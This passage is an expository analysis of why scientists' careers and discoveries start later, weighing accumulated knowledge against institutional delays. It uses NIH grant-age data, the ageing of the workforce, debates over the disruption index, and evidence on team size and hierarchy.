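Jones estimates that active careers began at about age 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000, but this doesn't show what young scientists were doing in the extra eight years. They may have been learning things that their predecessors didn't need to know. Or they may already have known enough and been waiting for a post, a laboratory or a grant, which is the institutional explanation. The best evidence for waiting comes from biomedical research in the United States.

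### Waiting for a post and a grant

After a doctorate, American biologists usually take a postdoctoral post, a temporary job in someone else's laboratory, and hope to move on to a tenure-track post, which can become permanent. In 1973, 55% of people with bioscience doctorates found a tenure-track post within six years. By 2006 only 15% did, according to *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States* (Matthews, Calhoun and colleagues, 2011).

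Many biologists competed for few permanent university posts. The number of postdoctoral posts in medicine and other life sciences nearly tripled, from 5,200 in 1981 to 14,450 in 2006, while full-time faculty posts in biology grew by only 58%, from 40,900 to 64,500. If biologists had stayed in temporary posts only because they needed more training, universities should have struggled to find qualified people for the permanent ones. Biologists therefore spent at least some of the extra years waiting for permanent posts, although people also learn while they wait.

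Biologists need money as well as a post before they can run a laboratory. Many get it from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, whose standard grant for an independent project is the R01. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) gives the average age at which people with PhDs won their first NIH grant in 1970 and 2004. Matthews and colleagues give average ages for all first-time winners in 1980 and 2008, and NIH (2026) gives them for recent years.

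| Year | Average age at first grant | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 34.3 | PhD holders |
| 1980 | 35.7 | All first-time winners |
| 2004 | 41.7 | PhD holders |
| 2008 | 42 | All first-time winners |
| 2021 | 43.4 | All first-time winners |
| 2024 | 43.9 | All first-time winners |
| 2025 | 43.1 | All first-time winners |

The average age at first grant rose by about six years between 1980 and 2008, or more than two years a decade, but by only about a year between 2008 and 2025. The achievement ages of laureates and inventors rose by less than one year a decade over the twentieth century. It is hard to believe that the amount to learn explains this pattern, because it would have had to grow nearly three times as fast from 1980 to 2008 as over the century, and then almost stop growing.

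NIH's policies fit the timing better. Its leaders were worried about the falling share of grants that went to newcomers, and they began to favour first-time applicants in the years before 2009. That share had dropped from 33.4% in 1980 to 23.9% in 2006, and it rose to 29.5% by 2009. *NIH initiatives to overcome age bias in grant offerings* (Yirka, 2017) describes a later analysis that also found the policies were working. So administrators can change the age at which people win their first grant, though this doesn't show that the younger winners were as well prepared as older ones.

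The fall in the average in 2025 does not mean that careers had become easier to start. The number of first-time winners dropped by 23% that year, from 2,254 to 1,735. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, from an American association of nursing leaders, reports that the success rate of applicants within ten years of their final degree fell from 26% to 19%. One reason was a new government policy requiring NIH to pay for multi-year grants in a single sum, which left less money for other applicants.

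### Does reputation decide who gets funded?

A funding system that rewards reputation could delay young scientists even if they had excellent ideas. Reviewers judge a proposal partly by the applicant's record, and a newcomer has a short one. In 2006, NIH funded 14.8% of proposals from first-time applicants and 17.5% of those from people it had funded before. Matthews and colleagues also asked American laureates how they had funded their prize-winning work. Some replied that they had been turned down by reviewers several times because they lacked experience or because the project seemed too risky.

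The gap has since become small for people early in their careers. In 2023, 29.8% of early-stage applicants and 31.9% of established ones won an R01 or equivalent grant, according to NIH (2026). Only 18.0% of new applicants who had passed the early-career limit won one. They may have had weaker proposals, but they also didn't get the preference that NIH gives to early-stage investigators. Someone who spends too long in postdoctoral posts can lose that preference before applying.

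If early-stage applicants succeed almost as often as established ones, bias against newcomers when applications are judged can't explain much of today's delay. Yet the median age of successful early-stage investigators was 40 in both 2024 and 2025. Most of the delay must therefore come before they apply, during doctoral and postdoctoral work, and the two explanations differ on why those years take so long.

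Matthews and colleagues compared grant winners with 96 people who won Nobel Prizes between 1980 and 2010 for biomedical research. The laureates published their prize-winning work at 41 on average, a year younger than the average first-time grant winner in 2008, and 61% published it before 42. Matthews and colleagues suggest that barriers to funding might be holding scientists back in the years when they do their best work.

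The comparison is weaker than it looks. Prizes often come long after the work, so many of these laureates did theirs well before 2008, when scientists also got their first grants at a younger age. Scientists can also make discoveries without holding a grant. Carol Greider was a graduate student of about 24 when she began publishing the work that won her a share of the 2009 medicine prize, and her adviser, Elizabeth Blackburn, held the grant that paid for it. Of the 45 American laureates whose funding Matthews and colleagues could verify, 16 had no NIH grant of their own for the early work, and seven of those worked on grants held by someone else.

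A late first grant may therefore do less harm to scientists whose supervisors let them follow their own ideas than to those who must work on their supervisor's ideas until they have their own funding. The age at first grant measures when a scientist becomes independent, which can be many years after they start doing useful research.

### An older workforce

The average age of all NIH grant holders rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008, while the average age at a first grant rose by six years. The share of grant holders younger than 37 fell from 36% to under 5%. Later starts can't explain the whole rise in average age. If grant holders were spread evenly between a starting age and a retirement age, starting six years later would raise their average age by only three years. Large generations must also have been growing older, or people must have been holding grants until later in life.

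The economist Bruce Weinberg, who studied the ageing of the American scientific workforce with David Blau, told Inside Higher Ed that the causes were demographic change and the end of mandatory retirement for academics. Until 1994, American universities could make professors retire at 70. When professors stay longer, fewer posts open up. A department with 100 professors who each stay for 30 years replaces about 3.3 of them a year. If they stay for 40 years, it replaces 2.5, so a quarter of the openings disappear and young scientists wait longer, even if their field hasn't changed.

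Older scientists also influence what their fields work on. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and two colleagues of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. As the scientists' careers went on, their papers combined earlier work in more unusual ways but became less disruptive. The average age of the papers they cited rose by about a month for every year of their careers.

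Cui's team used the American retirement reform to test whether an older workforce keeps older ideas in use. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* reports that after 1994 the papers cited by American academics became older relative to those cited by British academics, who had to retire at 65 until 2011. Comparing the two countries accounts for changes that affected both, such as easier access to old journals, but not for other changes that happened only in America.

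Another comparison covered more than 190,000 research teams whose corresponding author, usually the person in charge of the work, changed between papers. According to ERR Novaator's *Analüüs*, from Estonia's public broadcaster, the same team cited much newer work when a younger person was in charge. Steimer notes that when older scientists review papers, they may also steer authors towards literature that they themselves know.

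If that happens often, slow careers and the burden of knowledge partly overlap as explanations. Newcomers may have to master some older work because senior colleagues expect them to cite it, even though they could make discoveries without it. This part of the burden would shrink if fields had younger leaders. The citation data can't measure this part because they don't record whether the older work was useful.

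Cui, Wu and Evans asked in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (2022), an earlier version of the research, whether fields slow down because their scientists are old or whether young people avoid fields that have already slowed down. They measured slowing by the share of new topics in a field each year. Ageing usually came before the slowdown, and it predicted later topic turnover much better than turnover predicted later ageing. They acknowledge that this doesn't identify the cause, since something else might have affected ages first and topics afterwards.

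### How firmly does ageing reduce originality?

These studies rely heavily on the disruption index, and its critics have begun to question what it shows about age. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examines the result for ageing scientists using several other citation measures and calls for a broader rethink of how to interpret the index.

An October 2026 study covered about 206,000 researchers with careers of more than 40 years, according to *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”* in China Science Daily (王, 2026). As these researchers got older, they became less likely to publish highly disruptive papers but more likely to publish disruptive papers that later work did not displace. The chance of such a paper rose from about 1% at the start of a career to about 2.2% after 40 years.

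Physics World's *Experienced scientists produce more persistently disruptive research, finds study* (2026) presents this finding as a challenge to the idea that scientists become less innovative with age. Researchers outside the study were more cautious. Sam Arts of KU Leuven said that a paper can last in a citation network even if its ideas have no lasting intellectual influence. Balazs Aczel of Eötvös Loránd University pointed out that young scientists with disruptive ideas may invite senior colleagues to sign their papers, so the list of authors doesn't show who had the idea.

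Even the strongest version of the ageing result is about what scientists do after their careers begin. A 60-year-old who resists new ideas could slow a field without delaying anyone's first discovery. The institutional account can explain later starts only through the links described above: fewer vacancies, later grants, or senior scientists who make newcomers learn more than they need.

### Career incentives and narrower expertise

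Benjamin Jones's best evidence for the burden of knowledge is that people train for longer and still specialize more narrowly. But universities could also cause this narrowing if they reward people for staying in one field, and *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that they might.

They measured how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish more papers, using the relationship

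*F* ∝ *N*^β

where *F* is the number of fields a scientist has worked in, *N* is the number of papers, and β is higher for generalists. Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72. At that rate, ten times as many papers cover about five times as many fields. Giovanni Abbiendi, a specialised physicist, had a β of 0.23, so ten times as many papers cover only 1.7 times as many.

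Lin and colleagues sorted 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years into four groups by this measure. All four groups became less likely to produce highly disruptive papers over their careers, but generalists remained more likely to do so than specialists throughout. Late in their careers, generalists were about as likely to produce such papers as specialists were at the start of theirs. Generalists also published fewer papers each year.

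Universities that hire and promote people for publishing many papers would therefore favour specialists, even if specialists had no more to learn than before. Scientists also tend to resemble their doctoral advisers in how broad their research is, so a hiring bias could grow over generations. In all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues studied, the share of new scientists who became strong generalists fell over the twentieth century.

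The burden of knowledge predicts the same pattern. If each field takes longer to learn, people who enter many fields will spend more time learning and publish less, and fewer will choose to do it. Lin and colleagues didn't test why generalists became rarer or why careers start later, so their results fit both explanations.

### Laureates finished their doctorates later

Jones (2008) described the choice of how long to train with a simple model. A person chooses the number of years of training, *E*, that gives the largest total

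∫ *f*(*E*) *g*(*a*) d*a*, from *a* = *E* to *a* = *T*

where *f*(*E*) is the value of the training for research, *g*(*a*) is the person's natural ability at each age *a*, and *T* is when the career ends. Longer training makes each year of research more productive but leaves fewer years for it.

Suppose ability is constant, a career lasts 45 years including training, and research requires five years of training, beyond which more training adds nothing. People then train for five years and do research for 40. If new knowledge raises the minimum to nine years, they train for nine and do research for 36. Now suppose five years is still enough to learn everything they need, but laboratories fund only people with nine years of training. People again train for nine years, because they can't get funding with less. The length of training is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which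 one we are in.

Jones could date the highest degree, nearly always a doctorate, for 505 laureates. They received it at an average age of 26.5, and that average rose by about four years a century. The trend was similar within fields and countries, though closer to three years among those with American degrees. The overall increase is about half the eight-year delay he estimated in the start of active careers. Jones suggests that longer postdoctoral periods and more learning on the job could account for more of the delay, but those years are the hardest to classify as either training or waiting.

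Jones's data contain some evidence that institutions matter. Even within the same field, the age at which laureates completed their doctorates differed between countries by much more than chance would produce. Degree requirements probably caused the difference, since chemistry was presumably no harder to learn in one country than in another. Yet the rise of about four years remained when Jones compared people within the same country, so a shift in where laureates trained doesn't explain it. The cause must have operated in many countries, which could be true of either accumulating knowledge or the spread of longer doctorates from one university system to another.

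The rise in doctoral ages may explain only a small part of the rise in achievement ages. Jones and Weinberg estimate that each extra year before the doctorate delays prize-winning work by 0.3 years. At that rate, four extra years would delay it by about 1.2 years, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 2.1. This may understate the effect of a delay that affects all scientists, because the estimate comes from comparing individuals, who can finish late for personal reasons, such as illness, without having learned more.

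### Students interrupted by war

The world wars interrupted some students' training for reasons unrelated to their field. Jones identified laureates who had finished a first degree but not their doctorate when war broke out in 1914 or 1939, and compared them with the other laureates. He allowed for the general upward trend in age, and in some versions for field and country of birth.

| Outcome | First World War | Second World War |
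|---|---|---|
| Age at doctorate | 1.9 to 2.3 years later | 1.9 to 2.0 years later |
| Time between degrees | 2.2 to 2.8 years longer | 2.8 years longer |
| Age at prize-winning work | 0.3 to 0.4 years later | 2.3 to 2.7 years later |

The small effect of the First World War on achievement ages isn't strong evidence against a delay. Only ten laureates were between degrees in 1914, compared with 66 in 1939, and the estimate has a margin of error of more than five years either way, so there could still have been a true delay of two or three years.

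Jones concludes that people had to make up the training they had missed. If age alone made great scientists ready for important work, losing two years of study at 22 would have made little difference later. He also found that people who were 20 to 25 during either war were much less likely to make a great advance between 25 and 30, although the war was over by then.

The delay is probably exaggerated, because people who take a long time between degrees are more likely to be between them in any given year. Suppose two students graduate every year, and one finishes a doctorate in two years while the other takes six. The average is four years, but at any moment two fast students and six slow ones are working on their doctorates, and the average for these eight is five years. Comparing them with students in general would show a one-year delay even in peacetime. Researchers could measure this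 effect by making the same comparison for a peacetime year, such as 1925.

The returning students may also have finished their doctorates because universities expected one, whether or not the training made them better scientists. That is probably not the whole explanation, since few people could do advanced physics or chemistry without years of study. But the wars show at most that training is necessary, not why a student in 1980 needed more of it than a student in 1900. Jones also found that the long-term rise was almost the same after he allowed for the wars.

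### When physicists became younger

The history of physics is more useful here, because physicists' ages at training and at achievement both fell and then rose again. Between 1900 and 1927 physicists replaced much of their picture of matter and light with quantum mechanics, the theory of how nature behaves at the scale of atoms. Jones and Weinberg found that several things in the field changed at about the same time.

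| Measure in physics | Peak | 95% interval for the year of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Prize-winning work done by age 30 | 31% in 1923 | 1905–1942 |
| Prize-winning work done by age 40 | 78% in 1934 | 1924–1944 |
| Prize-winning work with an important theoretical part | 46% in 1933 | 1925–1942 |
| Tendency to cite recent papers | 1935 | 1930–1940 |

The share of laureates who had their doctorates by 25 also rose and then fell. Chemistry and medicine had no comparable period of youthful discovery.

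Jones and Weinberg calculated the average age of the work cited by the 100 most cited physics papers published each year. They subtracted the average for other sciences and engineering so that a general change in citation habits would not affect the result. Physicists who cite mainly recent papers presumably rely less on knowledge built up over a long time.

Werner Heisenberg's career shows how this could help a young person. At 21 he nearly failed his doctoral examination because he knew little about the nineteenth-century theory of electricity and magnetism. At 23 he developed matrix mechanics, the first consistent form of quantum mechanics, and two years later he formulated the uncertainty principle. Other leading physicists of the time were similarly young, with Wolfgang Pauli doing his prize-winning work at 25 and Paul Dirac at 26.

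Heisenberg made great discoveries without mastering much of what his predecessors had known, as the knowledge explanation would predict when a new theory makes old knowledge less useful. His case also illustrates the institutional explanation, because his examiners still required the old physics, and a slightly stricter panel might have delayed him for lacking knowledge he turned out not to need.

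The move towards theory explains only part of the change. Theorists did their prize-winning work 4.4 years earlier than experimenters, so even a rise in the share of theoretical work from zero to 46% would have lowered the average age by only about two years. The age at which physicists did this work also fell and then rose again within both groups, theorists and experimenters.

The newer citations could have come from young people entering physics, so Jones and Weinberg also followed individual physicists over time. Established physicists also turned to newer work, which suggests that the useful knowledge had changed, not just the people. This evidence is not conclusive, because a fast-growing field has more recent papers to cite even if the old ones are still important.

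This episode is the best evidence that the amount to learn affects the age of discovery. Careers alone could explain it only if universities had made it easier for young physicists, but not young chemists, to start, and had then reversed the change. That could have happened if universities suddenly created many posts in physics. Jones and Weinberg say they have not identified a cause and that the norms and institutions of science might also have played a part. The intervals for the peaks also overlap too much to tell whether training changed before achievement ages did.

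It is also a single episode, in which ages fell. It shows that a revolution can make an early start easier, but not that accumulating knowledge caused the whole increase in ages over the following decades, because physicists' careers also changed in many other ways during that time.

### Economists and inventors, who need fewer grants

Jones considered whether scientists stayed in training longer because research had become more expensive and they needed to earn a reputation before anyone would fund them. He countered that the age at which Nobel-winning economists did their great work also rose, although they had little need for large grants.

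The data behind this are thin. Jones studied only 53 economists, and the sharp rise in their average age at the doctorate up to 1960 comes largely from three of them. Maurice Allais, Ronald Coase and Richard Stone received their doctorates at 38, 41 and 44, long after they had obtained academic posts and begun successful research, so the date of the degree had almost nothing to do with when their training ended. The decline in very early doctorates is better evidence because it doesn't depend on such extreme cases. The share of future laureates who finished their highest degree before 25 fell from 32% before 1950 to 7% afterwards.

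The age at which economists produce their most cited work also varies greatly with the type of economics they do. Weinberg and Galenson (2019), in *Creative Careers*, ranked economics laureates from the most conceptual to the most experimental. Conceptual economists reason from assumptions, so their work contains many proofs and equations. Experimental economists, in this sense, draw general conclusions from accumulated facts, so they refer more often to particular places, periods and industries. The most conceptual laureate was most likely to publish his single most cited work at about 25, and the most experimental in his mid-fifties.

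With such a large gap, a modest shift from one kind of work to the other could noticeably change the average age. If conceptual economists did their best work at 35 and experimental ones at 50, raising the experimental share from 40% to 60% would add three years, even if nobody had more to learn or waited longer for a job. Jones's comparison of economists over time doesn't separate this shift from changes in training.

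Even a reliable rise among economists would count only against the idea that expensive research caused the delay. Slower careers could still explain it, because economists also take doctorates and need publications to compete for permanent posts. All of these steps could have become slower without large grants being involved.

Inventors are a better test, because many of them work for companies or for themselves and never apply for an academic post. Changes in university jobs and research grants alone can't explain the rise in their age at first patent. But companies might have begun to require longer degrees before hiring people as inventors, so the patent data don't rule out every institutional cause.

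Jones also considered whether education had become less efficient. He thought this unlikely, because efficiency would have to fall a great deal to delay careers by eight years, and because the laureates' biographies suggest they stayed focused during their studies. The biographies are weak evidence, because people who lost focus or gave up during a long apprenticeship are not among the laureates.

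### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The two explanations make different predictions about what would happen if either careers or knowledge changed while the other stayed the same.

| Change | If people have more to learn | If careers are slower |
|---|---|---|
| A new theory makes old knowledge unnecessary in one field | People in that field start earlier | Little change |
| Universities suddenly create many permanent posts | Little change in when people are ready | People start earlier |
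| Some young scientists get their own laboratories early | Their work is weaker at first | Their work is about as good |

Physics in the 1920s and 1930s is the closest example of a new theory, and it supports the explanation that there is more to learn. The shortage of permanent posts in American biology points to slower careers, as does the fact that the age at first grant largely stopped rising after NIH changed its policy. These results don't contradict each other. The age at which scientists make discoveries may have risen over the century mostly because there was more to learn, while much of the later delay in American biomedicine comes from competition for posts and money.

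The most direct test would be to give some young scientists early independence, and funding agencies already do something close to this. When an agency ranks proposals and funds those above a cut-off, the applicants just above and just below it have proposals of almost equal quality. Researchers could follow both groups for 20 years and compare their best work. If the applicants who narrowly missed funding spent the extra years learning things they needed, their later work should be better than what the funded group produced straight away. If they were only waiting, their work should be about as good but come later. The comparison would have to include people who left science, because the unfunded applicants who stayed would be an unusually determined group.

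## Do larger teams make up for narrower specialists?

Several researchers who each know a small part of a field can together know all of it. Specialisation doesn't have to slow discovery if they can combine their knowledge easily. Otherwise, each discovery takes more effort, even when the team knows as much as one generalist used to.

Suppose a problem requires a whole field's knowledge and each researcher masters a third of the field, so a team of three can solve it. If researchers later master only a sixth, the team needs six people. Suppose also that each person spends 2% of their working time keeping each colleague informed. Members of the team of three then have 96% of their time left for research, and members of the team of six have 90%, a small loss. If each colleague takes up 10% instead, the shares are 80% and 50%, so narrower expertise reduces each person's research time by more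 than a third.

Teams of narrower specialists may also have fewer ideas. In Benjamin Jones's model of inventors, partners help to carry out an idea, but someone has to think of it first, and people with narrower expertise think of fewer. Adding colleagues could fully make up for this only if people talking to each other could connect two facts as easily as one person who knows both.

### The growth of teams

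Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The increasing dominance of teams in production of knowledge*, measured team size by counting authors on 19.9 million papers published over five decades. In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Teams grew in 170 of the 171 subfields. The table compares the late 1950s with the late 1990s.

| Field | Authors per paper, late 1950s | Authors per paper, late 1990s | Share of papers with more than one author |
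|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.02 | 4.39 | 57% to 87% |
| Physics | 1.72 | 4.05 | 49% to 85% |
| Chemistry | 2.20 | 3.69 | 76% to 92% |
| Mathematics | 1.22 | 1.84 | 19% to 57% |
| Economics | 1.10 | 1.71 | 9% to 52% |

Only in the arts and humanities did people go on working alone, with single authors still writing more than 90% of papers.

Papers by teams also became more influential relative to papers by single authors. In science and engineering, team papers received 1.7 times as many citations on average in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Teams have more members who can cite their own work, but removing self-citations lowered the ratio by only 5% to 10% in some fields. The change was larger among the most heavily cited papers. In the 1950s, a single author was more likely than a team to write one of these papers in science. By the late 1990s, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely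 as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations.

Teams evidently produce influential work, but this doesn't show that they combine knowledge efficiently. A typical team in 2000 had more than three members, so a team paper with 2.1 times the citations of a solo paper had fewer citations per author. This would make teams less efficient if each member spent as long on the paper as a solo author, but citation records don't include hours, and a team member may work on several papers at once. Researchers may also save their most promising projects for teams, which would give teams an advantage even if working together added nothing.

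### Do small teams disrupt and large teams develop?

A paper can attract citations by opening a new line of research or by improving an existing one. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) used the disruption index to distinguish these two kinds of work across more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014.

An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), illustrates the difference with two physics papers that were cited about equally often. Per Bak and his colleagues proposed that some systems, such as a growing pile of sand, settle on their own into a state in which a small disturbance can set off an avalanche of any size. Most researchers who later cited their paper did not cite its sources. Wolfgang Ketterle's group cooled sodium atoms until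 they formed a Bose–Einstein condensate, in which many atoms behave like one quantum object. Researchers almost always cited that paper along with the work it built on. Ketterle shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work, so a paper that develops existing work can be a great achievement.

As teams grew from one member to fifty, the average disruption ranking of their work fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. A single author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Small teams tended to build on older and less popular work, and they waited longer for recognition.

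Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, and adjusted for about a hundred variables describing each paper's subject. Nearly two-thirds of the link between smaller teams and more disruptive work remained, so differences between scientists who like working alone and those who don't probably can't explain all of it. But the same scientist might try a speculative idea with one colleague and assemble a large group for an experiment with a well-understood plan. The kind of project would then determine the size of the team, and making a team smaller wouldn't make its work more disruptive.

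In their 2017 version, they also report that surprising combinations of cited journals, a sign that a team is combining distant knowledge, became more common as teams grew to eight to ten members. In larger teams they became rarer, eventually falling below the level of single authors. Even in medicine, the average paper in the late 1990s had fewer than five authors, so most teams were well below the size at which the advantage peaked. On this evidence, the growth of ordinary teams should have helped people combine ideas from different specialities, and only the largest collaborations would have become worse at it.

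### The dispute over reference lists

Larger teams cite more references. When a paper has a longer reference list, later papers that cite it are more likely to also cite one of its sources, which lowers its disruption score whatever it contributed. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) compares two biology papers. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA has two authors, six references and a score of 0.96. The 2001 paper on the human genome has more than 200 authors, 452 references and a score of −0.017. The number of references alone may explain some of that gap.

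Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, allowing for differences in their references and citations. They found that disruption fell only very slightly as teams grew, then began to rise with team size at about eight authors. They also object to Wu and colleagues' use of rankings, because most papers have almost the same score and a small difference in score can therefore make a large difference in rank. If scores were spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, for instance, a change of 0.005 would move a paper past a quarter of the others.

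Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that Petersen's team had counted citations only from the first five years, which is too soon to judge small teams, whose work takes longer to attract attention. They reran the regressions and, like Petersen's team, found that larger teams scored higher over short periods, but larger teams scored lower with ten or more years of citations. The same reversal appeared when they followed 676,831 papers from 2005 for five years and then for twenty, so it didn't come from comparing papers from different years.

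In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie tried a more direct correction on about 47 million publications. They randomly deleted references from team papers until the reference lists were as short as those in single-author papers, then recalculated the scores.

| Analysis | Citations counted | Correction for reference lists | Disruption as teams grow |
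|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Longest period available | None | Falls |
| Petersen and colleagues | 5 years | Statistical adjustment | Falls slightly, then rises from about eight authors |
| Lin, Li and Wu | 10 years or more | Statistical adjustment | Falls |
| Huang and Xie | 2 to 30 years, or no limit | Random deletion | Rises |

Huang and Xie's result doesn't depend on how long they counted citations, so small teams' late recognition can't explain it. But randomly deleting references can inflate a team's disruption score. Suppose a single author cites the ten works that matter most to a problem, and a team working on the same problem cites those ten and twenty minor ones. If we randomly cut the team's list to ten, only about three of the important works remain. Later papers that cite the team's paper along with one of the deleted sources now count as citing the team's paper alone,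 which raises its score. The team's paper would look more disruptive than the single author's even if both made the same contribution.

Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references changes which sources remain, and they treat it as a check on the index, not as proof that larger teams cause more disruption. Lin, Li and Wu instead use regressions that control for the length of each reference list without altering it, and these associate larger teams with less disruption over long periods. Deletion probably overcorrects, though it is hard to say by how much.

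### Comparing papers with one source at a time

Huang and Xie also devised a measure to avoid the problem. They calculated a paper's disruption score against one of its sources at a time and averaged the results, so that a longer reference list would not automatically lower the score. The average rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

They tested the measure on papers that experts had recognised as breakthroughs. It ranked a randomly chosen Nobel-winning paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one about 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the standard index. On a list of breakthroughs chosen by the journal *Science*, the standard index ranked the breakthrough higher only 26% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

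Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, answered in the same month with Ketterle's paper. The standard index gives it −0.55, which fits its role in extending an earlier discovery, whereas the new measure gives it +0.61. They traced the difference to obscure sources. If researchers have cited a paper 1,000 times and one of its sources only 100 times, at most 100 later papers can cite both. The paper's score against that source therefore can't be lower than

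(900 − 100) / 1,000 = 0.8

Most reference lists contain many little-known works, so a famous paper gets a high average almost regardless of how it affected its field. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the standard index, 106 had positive scores on the new one.

This helps to explain why the new measure is so good at finding prize-winning papers, which are usually famous too. It also weakens Huang and Xie's result about teams. Larger teams' papers receive more citations on average, so they would tend to score higher on this measure even if they were no more disruptive.

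Lin, Yang and Wu then compared papers with equally long reference lists (20, 30 or 40 works). Teams were more likely than single authors to produce papers that most strongly develop earlier work, those in the lowest 5% on the standard index. This is reasonable evidence that large teams do more of this kind of research. It doesn't establish that they do less of the disruptive kind, because a group can be common at both extremes, as Nobel-winning papers are according to the same study.

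The evidence from prizes is also inconclusive. Huang and Xie found that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, against 2.22 for other papers from the same broad field and decade. Yet most of the prize-winning papers that Li, Yin and colleagues studied had fewer than three authors. Both findings can be true because a few huge collaborations raise an average considerably. One paper with 1,000 authors would add about two to the average of 468 papers.

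These studies support the claim that larger teams more often develop existing work. The average difference in disruption between larger and smaller teams may be very small, and its direction depends on how researchers correct for reference lists. The studies don't show that specialists lose much by working together, because people may form large teams when a problem calls for developing existing work.

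### Crossing fields alone or with colleagues

A researcher who needs knowledge from another field can learn it instead of finding a partner. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Ryan Hill, Benjamin Jones and four colleagues used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers moved from their earlier work. They found that the further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had, and that this penalty has grown over the past five decades.

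People might change fields because their work is going badly, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. Hill and his colleagues therefore also looked at events that pushed or pulled researchers into new areas, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a substantial penalty. A growing penalty would make sense if newcomers to a field had more and more to learn. It also makes partners who already know the other field more valuable, since they don't have to start from the beginning. But Hill's group found the penalty among people who collaborated in different ways, so having colleagues doesn't seem to remove it.

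Teams also differ in the knowledge they choose to combine. Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025), in *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition*, measured whether the works in a paper's reference list cite each other. Their score is

(*n* − *m*) / (*n* + *m*)

where *n* is the number of references that cite none of the others on the list and *m* is the number that cite at least one. If eight out of ten references are independent in this sense, the score is 0.6. A high score suggests that the authors brought together work that few people had connected.

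Among 53.8 million papers from 1955 to 2017, those with more independent sources tended to be more disruptive. Small teams used such sources more often, as did teams whose members worked in the same place or had not worked together before. When Yu's team compared papers with similarly independent sources, the link between team size and disruption was noticeably weaker. So part of the difference in disruption between small and large teams seems to come from the material they choose rather than from time lost to coordination.

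The measure may predict disruption partly because of citation habits. If a paper's sources often cite each other, they belong to a closely connected literature, and later authors in that literature will probably cite several of them together. This alone would give the paper a low disruption score.

Yu and colleagues also found that papers built on independent sources received fewer citations and took longer to receive them. Scientists who need quick recognition to get a job or grant would therefore have a reason to avoid connecting distant work, even if they had the right colleagues.

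Funding agencies could try to offset this. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans recommends that they support "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". But in the 2017 version of his study, small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. This may be because reviewers prefer safe proposals, or because scientists feel obliged to carry out the plan they were funded for. Giving small teams more money through the same kinds of grants might therefore change little.

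### Hierarchy and newcomers

Teams of the same size can divide their work very differently. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (2022), Fengli Xu, Lingfei Wu and James Evans used authors' own statements about their contributions to calculate the share of each team's members who had led the research by directing it or writing it up. They then estimated this share for millions of other papers. Teams with a few leaders and many supporting members produced less novel work and more often developed existing ideas. In teams of the same size, the same person did more disruptive work when more members shared the lead.

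If that result is right, some of the apparent effect of team size is due to how teams are organised. A team of ten can draw on all its members' specialities if everyone helps to choose the problem, but only on one person's breadth if a single professor has the ideas. The comparison still relies on the disruption index, but holding team size constant removes one of the main reasons why reference lists differ.

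Teams with many first-time authors also appear to be more disruptive. Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, analysed more than 29 million articles from 1941 to 2020 and found this pattern in all 19 disciplines and in every decade. Larger teams were less disruptive than small ones when they had few beginners, but nearly as disruptive when they had many. Teams with beginners were more disruptive when the beginners' colleagues were early in their careers or had produced disruptive work before. Beginners' teams also tended to cite less popular sources.

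One might expect the opposite result if people need years of study before they can contribute. But the paper counts anyone without an earlier publication as a beginner, including doctoral students who have spent years in the field. The result is therefore better evidence that experienced scientists get attached to established ideas than that beginners can contribute without knowledge.

The relationship is also weak. The correlation across all papers is 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for only about 1% of the variation in disruption rankings. Disruption was highest when all the authors were beginners, but this may reflect errors in the data. If a database doesn't link two spellings of a name, it will list an experienced scientist as a beginner, and this would happen more often in older records. Older records also tend to have missing references, which can raise disruption scores.

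### Three reasons why teams grow

Specialisation is one reason for researchers to form larger teams. Another is expensive equipment, which takes many people to build and run. Scientists may also add authors to share credit. Two people who each write one paper a year can put both names on both papers and have two publications each, without doing more work or becoming more specialised.

Equipment can't be the whole explanation, because teams grew by 51% in mathematics and 55% in economics, where most researchers need little of it. Teams grew much more in physics (135%) and medicine (118%). Equipment and customs about who counts as an author may explain some of the difference. The growing number of scientists explains little of this growth. Wuchty and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of researchers in a field was associated with teams only 2% larger, which would account for about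 9% of the growth in team size.

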